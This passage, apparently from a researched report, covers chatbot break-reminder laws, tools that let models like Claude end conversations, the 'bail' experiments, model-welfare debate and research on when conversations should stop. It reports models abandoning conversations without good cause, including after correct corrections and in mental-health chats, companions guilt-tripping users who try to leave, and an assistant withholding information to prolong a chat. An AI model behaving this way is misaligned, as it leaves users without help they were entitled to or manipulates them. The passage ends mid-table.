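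By June 2026, eleven states had such laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). They usually require a notice every three hours, but MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Connecticut and Washington as requiring hourly notices for minors. In September 2026, California's governor signed further child-safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

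The laws' definitions matter as much as their intervals. New York's law covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the law may not cover a general assistant, even when someone uses it as a confidant. California's law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, apart from listed exceptions such as customer service. Gluck notes that this definition may include general-purpose assistants.

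No published trial seems to have tested whether these notices shorten sessions or help people leave when they want to. In *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, New York's governor presented the three-hour notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", but the notice only has to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The people in Vecchione and colleagues' study already knew that and kept talking to chatbots. One of them, who had a romantic relationship with a chatbot persona, said he was certain it was a program and also described his physical response to it.

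California's three-hour interval is also long enough that a user who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night would never see a mid-session reminder. Gluck adds that the law applies to "continuing" interactions but doesn't define how long a pause must be to restart the three hours. Half the conversations on Chai on one day in October 2022 had ten messages or fewer, and most conversations of that kind would end before a three-hour notice appeared.

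From July 2027, California's law will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services and to describe their protocols. The reports can't include anything else, so they won't show whether the reminders work. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to different reminder intervals, then recording who stops, who returns an hour later and who had already wanted to stop.

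### Laws about the goodbye itself

A reminder to take a break doesn't change the chatbot's next reply. A teenager can see the reminder, type "I should go" and read that the companion will be lonely. According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the state's bill would have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from emotionally manipulating users to maximise engagement. The final law does not require this.

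The Oregon and Washington laws address this only for minors. Oregon will require companies to take reasonable measures against replies that answer a user's wish to leave with simulated distress or loneliness, or that try to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington's bill text has a similar rule, which also covers users who want to spend less time on the app or delete an account. The law also restricts statements that discourage breaks.

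These rules fit emotional neglect closely but fit the "one more thing" message poorly, because that message works through curiosity and expresses no distress. Washington's list of banned techniques begins with "including", so a court might extend it to cliffhangers, but only if they prolong an emotional relationship. For now, the clearest prohibitions cover tactics that users resent, and the most effective tactic in the experiments may remain legal.

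A ban on every reply that continues the conversation after a goodbye would go too far, because some farewells suggest suicide. Answering one of those with "Take care!" ends the conversation too early, and all four laws require companies to have a protocol that directs such users to crisis services. The farewell audit used neutral goodbyes after casual chat, so its results don't apply to these cases.

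Enforcement differs by state. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties. In California and Oregon, people who are harmed can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its consumer-protection law.

The largest recent state action relies on that older kind of law. On 14 October 2026, eight states separately sued OpenAI, alleging violations of state consumer-protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust, for example by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another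 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

On the same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a multistate investigation had found potential consumer-protection and privacy violations. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, and the states warned that a buyer could lift those limits.

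## Tools that let a model end a conversation

An ordinary chat model has to answer every message, even when a user insults it repeatedly. A few developers have given their models an end-conversation tool, which closes the chat to further messages. Anthropic's Claude has had one since 2025. Under a usage policy in force since 12 November 2026, closing the chat is Anthropic's main response to users who are persistently cruel to the model.

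### From tool call to locked thread

The model's instructions briefly describe an end-conversation tool, giving its name, what it does and when to use it. At each turn, the model can write an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool. When the surrounding software finds a call to this tool, it locks the thread. Training and the wording of the instructions can make the call more or less likely, as they can with the end-of-turn token.

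Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, describe the instructions that Claude Opus 4 had in July 2025. The model read that the tool would close the conversation and "prevent any further messages from being sent". It also had four conditions to follow:

- use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation;
- never use it where there may be a risk of self-harm, suicide, a mental health crisis or violence;
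- give the user an explicit warning first;
- if the user has asked for the chat to end, get confirmation that they understand the ending is permanent.

Anthropic made the feature public on 15 August 2025. A screenshot in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) shows a user asking for a demonstration. Claude warns that nobody will be able to send more messages in the chat and asks the user to confirm. After the user agrees, the chat shows a notice that Claude has ended it and, at the bottom, buttons for starting a new chat and giving feedback.

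The lock applies to one thread, so the user's other conversations stay open and the user can start a new one immediately. The user can also edit or retry an earlier message in the closed thread, which opens a new branch from that point. Anthropic kept this option so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that matter to them. If Claude closes a thread about someone's novel at the fortieth message, the writer can edit the thirty-fifth message and continue with everything before it intact.

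### Bing Chat, Auren and Claude

Microsoft's Bing Chat could already end conversations in 2023. According to Ensign and colleagues, either a classifier (a separate program that screens the text) or a rule in the model's prompt could trigger the ending. Versions of the prompt that users posted online told the model to stop responding when it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". People complained that Bing ended conversations too often, sometimes for no apparent reason. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because the feature mainly served to avoid controversial output. The rule about tension is also very broad, since even correctly pointing out a mistake can create tension.

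Auren, a subscription app for personal growth from Elysian Labs, runs on Claude but has its own tool. The model can block a user from all of their chats for a period that it sets. Blocks get longer after repeated or very serious breaches and can become permanent, though usually only for abuse or serious violations of the app's terms.

| | Bing Chat, 2023 | Auren | Claude, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
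| What ends the chat | A classifier, or the model under a prompt rule | The model, with a tool | The model, with a tool |
| When | Tension, hostile users or controversial output | Mainly abuse or serious breaches, for long blocks | After redirection has failed, or at the user's request |
| What closes | The conversation | All chats, for a set time or permanently | One thread |

Of the three, Claude has the narrowest conditions for ending a conversation and the least restrictive lockout. A user loses the last part of one thread if Claude ends a conversation by mistake, while a mistaken ending on Auren can lock a paying customer out of the whole app.

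### The October 2026 policy

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on 8 October, including one on abusive behaviour towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and applies only in extreme cases, where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, or testing and research.

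EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that closing the chat is the primary response to such abuse on the general assistant Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for abuse. But a general clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn users or limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects any violation. Anthropic could therefore presumably suspend an account for cruelty to Claude, although it has presented closing the chat as the normal response.

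The rule also covers developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, and the customers of the products they build. But Anthropic introduced the tool only in its own consumer chat products, and at first only for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A company that builds a customer-service bot on Claude can add its own way to end conversations, as Elysian Labs did for Auren.

*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends chats, so outsiders can't check the company's statement that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but this total doesn't show how many chats Claude ended, because ending a chat leaves the account open.

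Even if the vast majority of users never saw a model end a chat, we would still know little about how many chats end this way. Suppose one chat in 2,000 did and everyone had 100 chats a year. If the endings fell at random, about 5% of users would see at least one that year. If nearly all of them fell on a small group of abusive users, almost nobody else would see any. A useful report would give the number of endings, the number of users affected and, from a sample reviewed by people, the share of endings that broke the tool's own conditions.

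### How often models leave when they can

In the absence of product data, the best evidence comes from experiments. Ensign and colleagues offered models an exit in three ways and called its use a "bail":

- **Bail tool:** the model can call a tool.
- **Bail string:** the model can write a fixed word that signals an exit.
- **Bail prompt:** after a reply, the software inserts a temporary message that asks whether the model would rather leave, records the answer and deletes the exchange.

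The bail tool and the bail string require little extra computation, but they put the option to leave in the model's standing instructions. A model can lose track of that option in a long conversation, or treat it as a hint to leave and steer the chat towards a close. The bail prompt avoids both problems but requires more computation. Some models also favour whichever option comes first, so the team tested both orders.

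The experiments used real conversations from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a similar collection. Three open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, wrote a new reply to every user message, with the original conversation up to that point as context. The team counted a conversation as a bail if the model used the exit option at any point, because a working tool would have closed the chat there. The bail rate therefore rises with conversation length. A model with a 1% chance of leaving at each message would leave about 10% of ten-message conversations.

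The models chose to leave 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues then corrected these figures for two problems.

The replies already in the conversations came from other models, which made bailing more likely. In a separate check, such replies raised bail rates by up to four times. GPT-4 often answered "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", and other models frequently bailed after it. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's more varied replies had a similar effect, and the team has no good explanation for this.

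Some bails were also misunderstandings. If a user had been asking for translations, the model might treat the question about leaving as the next text to translate. If a user had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the document, the model might mistake the question for the document. Of the Qwen model's 8,319 bails on WildChat, 1,852 (22%) were errors of these kinds. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only three of these errors, or 166 if the model reasoned step by step first.

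Dividing the original range by four gives 0.07% to 8%, and then correcting for misunderstandings lowers it to 0.06% to 7%. These final figures are rough. Four was the largest effect in the check, so dividing by it may overcorrect for some models. The 22% figure comes from one model and applies only to the bail prompt.

Neither range is an estimate for Claude. The three models had no instruction to treat leaving as a last resort, and under all three methods they were told that their choice would not affect the current conversation. A model that chose to leave under those conditions might not do so if leaving locked out the user.

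### What makes them leave

The team grouped the Qwen model's bails on WildChat by situation. Harmful requests and abusive users were common, as expected. The model also bailed when users gave it a new name, claimed to be the assistant themselves, asked for an image it couldn't make, or brought up something disgusting, such as a six-month-old tuna sandwich.

Some of these exits would have been clear failures in a product. The model sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and its stated reason was that it could no longer be trusted to give accurate information. It also left some emotional conversations, including ones where the user wrote in capital letters or talked about writer's block. A model's account of its own reasons can be unreliable, but the user loses the conversation either way. Ensign and colleagues call such exits "overbail". They cite the strict conditions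 on Claude's tool as one remedy, but warn that a last-resort rule may also block some justified exits.

To compare more models, the team built BailBench, a set of 1,630 short prompts in 163 categories drawn from those situations and an existing list of harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt ten times with each method. The median bail rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. The rates varied widely with the model, the method and the wording of the offer.

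A low score on BailBench doesn't mean that a model leaves for good reasons. About 90% of the prompts concern harm, so a model that stayed for every harmful request and left on all the others would score about 10%. The benchmark also uses single messages, so it can't test the cases Claude's tool is meant for, which are persistent requests and abusive users.

### Leaving is different from refusing

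A refusal is a reply that doesn't do what the user wants. After refusing to write malware, a model can still help the same user with a cover letter, but bailing ends the conversation. If models bailed only when they also refused, developers could use refusal rates, which they already measure, to predict how often models would bail.

Ensign and colleagues found that models sometimes bail, or leave a conversation, without refusing a request. When models continued real conversations, this happened in up to 13% of them, depending on the model and method. On BailBench, the figure was under 2% for most models and no more than 10% for nearly all. Prompts designed to get around a model's safety training tended to reduce refusals and increase bails. The team also tested versions of Qwen3-8B that other developers had altered to stop refusing. In these versions, bails without a refusal rose from 3%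 to as much as 31% with some methods, but with the bail prompt they fell in two of the three versions.

The figures for the bail tool and the bail string depend on an approximation. A model that calls the tool may write nothing else, so there is no reply to classify as a refusal. The team therefore measured the two rates separately for each prompt and multiplied them:

P(bail without refusal) ≈ P(no refusal) × P(bail)

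This formula assumes that the model is equally likely to bail on a given prompt whether or not it would have refused. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and bails half the time. The formula gives 25%, but if every bail happened on an attempt where the model would have refused, the true figure would be 0%. The approximation is safer for prompts that a model almost never refuses, such as a request to call it "bro".

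Models with high refusal rates didn't clearly have high bail rates, but the statistical tests were inconclusive. The best reason to treat refusing and bailing as distinct is that models left conversations over name changes and corrections that gave them nothing to refuse. A developer who adds an exit therefore has to test it directly.

### The welfare of the model

Anthropic built its tool mainly in case models have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in a morally important way. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether they do. It argues that offering an exit makes sense even if the chance that it helps is small, because an exit takes little to provide. Ensign and colleagues add an argument from consent, taken from Robert Long of Eleos AI Research. Without an exit, a model can write that it wants to leave an abusive conversation and still have to answer the next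 message.

The supporting evidence is behavioural. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. These behaviours don't establish that the model experiences anything. Expert estimates don't settle the question either. Goa reports that internal estimates of the chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was conscious ranged from 0.15% to 15%. In 2025, Kyle Fish, Anthropic's first dedicated welfare researcher and a co-author of the bail study, publicly put the chance for then-current models at about 15%.

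Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the premise. In an essay that Goa quotes, he calls AI systems "internally hollow" and says that Anthropic's reasoning is circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that treats its moral status as uncertain, and Claude then behaves as if it were uncertain. This is a good reason not to treat what Claude writes about itself as independent evidence. The objection applies somewhat less to bail behaviour, because developers did not deliberately train the models in the study to leave. But they did train them to avoid harmful requests, which account for many of the bails. Training can also hide evidence, since a model trained to be helpful at all times might stop showing signs of distress, whatever caused them.

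Suleyman also warns that people may be unable to control an AI system that believes it has rights. Claude's tool adds little to that danger because it only closes one chat, and Anthropic decides when Claude may use it and can remove it.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, raise the opposite objection, that the exit may harm Claude if Claude does have welfare. They distinguish the trained model from its instances, each of which begins with a new conversation. They argue that only an instance has a continuous set of beliefs and desires, since two instances can run at once without sharing information, and one may act like a careful research assistant while another acts like a political zealot. They conclude that if either has welfare, it is the instance, and that closing its conversation for good ends its life. Because the tool's description mentions only a closed chat,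 the instance would be ending its life without informed consent. They argue that letting the user restart from an earlier message doesn't solve this, because few people would count being reset to their 2015 selves as surviving.

If Goldstein and Lederman are right, the tool is a small part of the problem. Every conversation stops eventually, nearly always because the user leaves, and Claude's tool only ends a few chats sooner, when they have already gone badly. They accept that their argument raises the same question about ordinary use. They also allow that a saved chat might be more like dreamless sleep than death if somebody later continues it. Claude's optional memory, which EconoTimes says can carry context between chats, makes instances slightly less separate, although a few remembered facts are far from a continuous mental life.

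A developer could easily address Goldstein and Lederman's complaint about consent by stating the consequences in the tool's description. The bail tool and the bail string in the experiments nearly did this. They told models that leaving would clear their context, and many models left anyway. The team had avoided the words "end the conversation" in case they put models off, but some models bailed more often when it tried a version with that wording. This makes it hard to interpret a bail as a considered choice about survival. Goldstein and Lederman's question to Claude has a similar weakness, because Claude first called the exit a reasonable safeguard and became unsure only after they asked whether leaving was more like suicide.

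### The effect on users' habits

Letting a model end a conversation might be worthwhile even if models feel nothing. People who get used to abusing a chatbot may start treating other people the same way, and ending the chat is a mild consequence for the abuse. Goa quotes Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq, who defends Anthropic's rule on grounds that don't depend on models being conscious. He argues that AI systems reflect at scale what people put into them.

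This argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, but it does need evidence that people become kinder after a chatbot leaves, and no published trial seems to have tested this. A badly timed exit could also teach people the wrong lesson. Ensign and colleagues warn that someone who asks about a normal bodily function may feel ashamed if the model leaves.

Users don't have a clear practical reason to be polite, either. EconoTimes describes a 2024 study in which rude prompts often lowered performance on tasks in three languages. It also describes a 2025 test of 50 multiple-choice questions, in which ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite ones.

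### Users who need help

Closing a chat can abandon someone in danger. Claude's instructions rule out using the tool in such cases, even if the user is abusive. This rule matters because a person in crisis may also be insulting and ignore every attempt to redirect the conversation.

The safeguard works only if the model recognises the danger. In the bail study, the Qwen model sometimes left conversations about mental health, and the team gives a question about self-harm as an example of a situation that can lead to a bail. The models in the study had no rule like Claude's, so the results show why an exit needs one, but not how often Claude makes the same mistake. Anthropic asks users to report surprising endings, but someone in crisis is unlikely to fill in a feedback form. Regularly reviewing a sample of ended chats would be a better way to find such cases.

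Ensign and colleagues mention a risk that instructions letting a model end a conversation might lead it to expect a hostile one and trust the user less. This could affect people whose chats never end early, so counting ended chats wouldn't detect it.

### The new chat that opens at once

A common objection to Claude's tool is that it barely stops anyone. An abusive user can open a new chat within seconds or edit an earlier message and continue almost where they left off.

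Ending a conversation is a weak punishment because the user can start a new one. It protects the model better if any harm builds up within a conversation, since a new chat normally starts without the earlier abuse in its context. If the harm depends on the total amount of abuse, the tool helps only when the interruption makes some users give up. It also disrupts repeated attempts to wear down a refusal, though a user who edits an earlier message can recover most of the conversation.

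A stronger lock would meet this objection but make mistakes more harmful. Being able to start a new chat easily also protects people whose chats Claude has wrongly closed, including those who need help. An Auren-style block on every chat would stop a persistent abuser, but it would also leave a vulnerable user with nobody to write to. Given how often the models in the experiments left for poor reasons, a weak lock is the better default for a general assistant. Anthropic can still suspend accounts in the rare cases where someone keeps returning to abuse the model.

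### Conversations that have run their course

These tools are meant for handling abuse, harmful requests and, on Claude, explicit requests to close the chat. They don't cover conversations that are simply over. In the boiling-water example, the user wrote "No, that's all. Bye." The message wasn't abusive, and the user hadn't asked for the chat to be locked, so Claude's conditions would rule out the tool.

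Someone who is tired of a chatbot sending the last message could ask Claude to end the chat. But Claude would first have to warn the user that the ending was permanent and wait for confirmation, so the user would have to read another reply and write another message before the chat ended.

Locking the thread would also be a poor way to end an ordinary conversation, because the same user might come back the next day to ask about boiling points at altitude and find the chat closed. A brief goodbye without a question would be enough, and the model needs no tool to write one. Exits that stop a reasoning model from overthinking, or stop an agent that has failed at its task, are used when work is over, but they don't prevent the user from sending another message.

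Ensign and colleagues suggest making replies optional, so that a model could leave a message unanswered while the chat stayed open. They proposed this for upset users, who might calm down or change the subject, but didn't test it. It also comes closer to what an ordinary ending needs, because "Thanks, bye" could be the last message in a conversation. The app would then need to show that it had received the message, or the user might think it had crashed.

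## Training and testing the right moment to end

A model can easily write a brief goodbye, but it also has to recognise when one is due. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. At each step, someone either stops with what they have or gives something up to see what comes next. In a conversation, the rule is to continue while the expected value of another turn to the user exceeds what is given up for it, which is mostly the user's time.

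### When another turn is worth having

The rule can be written as

V(s) = max(0, E[g + V(s′)] − c)

Here s is the conversation so far, g is what the user gains from the next turn, c is the burden that turn puts on the user, and s′ is the conversation after it. E is the average over possible outcomes. Stopping adds nothing, so its value is 0.

The term V(s′) matters because some turns are useful only for what they lead to. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. Asking for the weight takes 1 unit of the parent's time and gains nothing by itself. The next turn takes another unit and supplies the dose, which is worth 10. Asking therefore has a value of −1 + (10 − 1) = 8, but a model that counted only the immediate gain from the next turn would stop.

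A model can also make another turn worthwhile by leaving useful information out of its answer. ChatGPT gave the user a reason to continue when it left the stylist's mistake out of its answer about the wolf cut. If that detail was worth 3 units, including it would have given the user all 3, while withholding it left the user with 2 after subtracting 1 for the extra turn. Rewarding each worthwhile turn would still encourage the model to withhold information, so training has to reward the total value of the conversation from its first message.

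Developers can rarely observe this value. Users usually leave without comment, and developers can't tell from a log what one more turn would have achieved. Some benefits come much later, such as a parking appeal that succeeds after six weeks.

### How well people end their own conversations

One alternative is to copy how people end conversations. A 2021 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and colleagues examined 932 conversations. The Harvard Gazette (2021) reported that only about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted. That figure must come from the study's 126 laboratory conversations, because the team asked only one person about each of the other 806.

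Mastroianni gives a fuller account in *Do conversations end when people want them to?* on his blog, Experimental History. The 806 people in the survey described their most recent conversation, usually with someone they knew well. 17% said it had ended when they first felt ready, 48% said it had gone on too long, and 34% had never felt ready for it to end.

In the laboratory part, the team paired 366 people and told them to talk for as long as they liked, between 1 and 45 minutes. The researchers interrupted 57 of the 183 pairs at the time limit and left them out of the main results. Among the rest, 16% of participants said the conversation had ended when they wanted, 52% had wanted it to end sooner and 31% had wanted it to continue. Only 30% of the conversations ended when at least one of the two people wanted. According to Scientific American, both people wanted to talk longer in 10% of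 the conversations.

Conversation partners' preferred endings were 10 minutes apart on average, and their guesses about each other's preferences were wrong by 9 minutes. In a further study, the team checked whether the wish to leave was a passing mood. Of the people who had felt ready to leave at some point, 91% still felt that way at the end.

A model trained to stop where people stop would therefore learn a timing that about five in six of these participants didn't want. In The Conversation (2021), a response to the study argued that people who overrun are cooperating so that they can part without offending each other. The model might also learn this politeness, which serves no purpose with a machine because a user can close the chat window without offending anyone.

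Participants who wanted to talk longer were as happy as those who stopped on time, and both groups were happier than those who talked too long. Mastroianni concludes that it is better to leave early. That is sensible advice for a chat between strangers, but a language model that stops early can leave out information the user needs, such as the last two of five steps for resetting a router.

### Learning from when users leave

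Naous and colleagues tested how well the models they had trained to imitate users could recognise the end of a conversation. They took PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, and compared the points where the models produced the end-of-conversation token with the users' actual departures. The score, F1, combines precision, the share of predicted endings that were real, with recall, the share of real endings that the model found:

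F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 out of 100, and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 56.8. Ordinary assistants told to play the user scored between 1.4 and 15.3. GPT-4o scored lowest, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee this skill. If precision and recall were equal, the best model would miss more than a third of endings, and more than a third of its predicted endings would be wrong.

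The training data also records when users left but not why, so the model learns the same thing from a user who left in frustration as from one who left with a complete answer. An assistant could reasonably use a prediction that the user will leave to omit a closing offer, because a user who wants more can still write. The prediction would be a poor basis for closing a chat or cutting an explanation short.

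Two ordinary assistants connected to each other can keep exchanging farewells until the software running them reaches a limit, because each has to answer the other's goodbye. Naous and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivey and colleagues in which simulated users tended to "chat endlessly". Developers who let AI agents negotiate or book appointments with each other therefore need an end signal that both sides recognise. A tester can check for this problem by counting the messages after the first goodbye.

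### A silent listener on sales calls

Stopping is easier to study in sales calls because the records show whether the customer bought. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) uses 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications company offered its mobile customers a new electricity contract. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and the failed ones took up 82% of the salespeople's time.

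The team built a stopping agent, a version of GPT-4.1 that reads the transcript at set times and outputs either "wait" or "quit". It never speaks to the customer. A sale counts as 1, and waiting costs what the salesperson could have earned on other calls:

cost of waiting = (success rate / average call length) × seconds until the next decision

If 5.5% of calls end in a sale and the average call lasts 195 seconds, each second of calling yields about 0.00028 sales. When a call has another 135 seconds to run, spending that time on new calls would yield about 0.038 sales, so staying on the line is worthwhile only if the chance of a sale is above roughly 4%.

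Manzoor and colleagues worked out with hindsight when each past call should have ended, and used the results as training examples. For a failed call, the right choice was to quit at the first opportunity, and for a successful one it was to wait throughout. They trained the agent to make these choices from the transcript up to each point, then used a separate set of calls to set the confidence level at which the agent would quit.

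The results below compare the agent's choices with what the salespeople did. The later campaign took place six months after the first and targeted customers of a cheaper brand, and the team didn't retrain the agent for it.

| Campaign | Decision times | Sales kept | Sales lost | Call time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 and 90 seconds | 128 of 132 | 3% | 36% |
| Original | 30, 60 and 90 seconds | 110 of 132 | 17% | 54% |
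| Later | 60 and 90 seconds | 328 of 405 | 19% | 29% |
| Later | 30, 60 and 90 seconds | 275 of 405 | 32% | 48% |

According to the paper's abstract, the version with the 54% saving preserves "nearly all sales", but the breakdown by salesperson shows that it lost 22 of the 132. The more cautious version kept 130 sales according to the introduction, but 128 according to the detailed results.

On the later campaign, the cautious version's losses rose from 3% to 19%. Manzoor and colleagues still count this as a success because they assume that salespeople would spend the saved time on new calls, which would raise expected sales by 10%. For a chat assistant, the 19% matters more. A company can replace one customer with another, but helping another user does nothing for the person whose conversation ended too early.

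The agent beat simpler rules on the original campaign. Hanging up after a fixed time, whatever the limit, produced fewer expected sales than the salespeople achieved. Versions of GPT-4.1 that only predicted whether a call would succeed, and quit when success looked unlikely, did better than the salespeople but worse than the agent. The agent's training also took into account the downside of each further wait and what the next decision time might reveal.

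Salespeople seem to have relied on an explicit signal, "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which came up in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls. The agent also quit on subtler signs, such as a customer still asking who was calling. An assistant that waits for the word "bye" would also miss most endings, since most chatbot users leave without saying it.

The training method doesn't carry over directly to an assistant. The stopping agent is silent, so waiting doesn't change the call, and the recording shows exactly what would have happened if the agent had waited. An assistant's replies, however, affect whether a conversation succeeds. If a developer labelled every failed chat as one that should have ended sooner, the model could learn to give up on users whom a better answer would have helped.

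### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, dealt with this by simulating what happens after each reply. GPT-4o mini plays a user with a particular goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Task success measures the final result, such as whether the code works. The token count covers what the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each token. An AI judge scores engagement from 0 to 1.

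In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, assumes the user also wants to convert the text to lower case and remove common words, and its final code fails. The CollabLLM version first asks what the user needs, then writes code that passes every test. A judge that looked only at the first reply rated the original model's higher because it seemed more complete, but the reward based on simulated continuations was much higher for CollabLLM's question.

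In simulated conversations about difficult maths problems, the best CollabLLM version used an average of 2,370 tokens per conversation, down from 3,400, while its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to each write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model, and 15.6% less than those who used a version prompted to ask questions. One user of the prompted version complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

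The user study couldn't test endings because every participant had to complete at least eight turns. The model may also have learned little about endings from the simulated users. GPT-4o mini scored only 15.3 when Naous and colleagues tested whether it could tell when a user would leave, although the two studies used different instructions.

The reward also penalizes length while rewarding engagement, which can encourage the model to continue. If λ is 0.0005, the token penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after 2,000 tokens. After that, an extra question adds no further penalty, and it raises the reward if the judge finds it engaging. A developer who wanted the model to stop at the right point could remove the cap and, instead of scoring engagement, ask users whether the conversation was worth their time.

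Wu and colleagues also tested the models on questions that were either ambiguous or clear. CollabLLM gave fewer premature answers, asking for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But the share of clear questions that got a direct answer fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so more than a quarter of them took an unnecessary extra turn.

### Yielding and staying silent in speech

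In a text chat, the user marks the end of a message by pressing a button. A voice assistant has no such signal, so it has to tell a pause from the end of the user's turn. It also has to stop talking when the user interrupts. Some newer speech models are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills with 4,691 short pieces of conversation, about half of them from real recordings. In the stop test, a user cuts in with something substantial while the model is talking. The ten models that took this test stopped in 94.7% to 100% of cases, but their average delay ranged from 0.96 to 5.20 seconds. The test sets no time limit, so a model that talks over someone for five seconds still passes. Moshi was the fastest to stop, but it stayed silent while the user finished in only 70.7% of the cases where it had stopped. Gemini 3.1 Flash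 Live and GPT-Realtime-2.1 stopped every time, after less than two seconds, and always stayed silent afterwards.

Models were far worse at responding to a hint. A listener who says "yeah, yeah" during a long explanation often means that they have understood and the speaker can wrap up. The models rightly kept talking in 85.4% of these cases, but when they did, they shortened the explanation only 4.5% of the time.

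Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, studied silence in 176 unscripted conversations. They found moments when one person paused, the other stayed quiet and the first went on, and they put speech systems in the listener's place at 300 of these pauses. At another 300 points, where the listener had replied, they compared the length of the systems' replies with the listener's.

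| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed | Length of reply, relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% | 3.4 times |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% | 7.8 times |
| GPT Realtime (standard setting) | 2% | 17% | 81% | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% | 3.3 times |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% | 1.4 times |

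Moshi and PersonaPlex are full-duplex models that the team ran itself. In the remaining cases, a system made sounds without words or returned no audio. Grok rarely spoke during the pause, but only because it was so slow that the person had usually started talking again by the time it answered.

The three commercial systems had little control over whether they replied, because separate software requested a response after a short silence, usually 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. GPT Realtime produced no words at only 5% of pauses when the team tried it with a different detector, which tries to judge from the words whether the speaker has finished. But in DuplexAct, a newer version of GPT Realtime waited correctly 99.8% of the time. Bastani and Modarressi attribute such differences to how each test decides that a turn is over, so the results reflect the whole setup more than the model itself.

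The length figures may also be unreliable. About nine in ten replies from the two full-duplex models reached the 30-second limit, and the team later found that faults in its test software could have inflated their length. That problem hardly affects Grok's ratio, which is the closest to a person's.

Both tests also use what a person did as the right answer. This works fairly well for a pause, because the speaker did go on, but less well for length, because someone who asks a voice assistant how to appeal against a fine may want a longer answer than a friend would give in conversation.

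### Four kinds of test conversation

YapBench covers answers that should be short, and BailBench covers single messages that might prompt a model to leave. A test of endings needs whole conversations in which the tester knows what the user wants and when the user has got it. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) has a similar setup for business voice agents. Each of its 213 scenarios gives a simulated caller a goal and rules for every choice, and specifies what the company's database should contain at the end. A tester can use the same design for chat and include four kinds of conversation.

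| Conversation | Example | Premature ending | Late ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | The user has the boiling point of water and says goodbye | Not possible | The model asks another question |
| Unfinished | The user has three of the five steps for resetting a router | The model treats the answer as complete | Not possible yet |
| Hopeless | The user wants to track a parcel, but the model has no access to the courier's data | The model gives up without saying who could help | The model keeps suggesting things that can't work |
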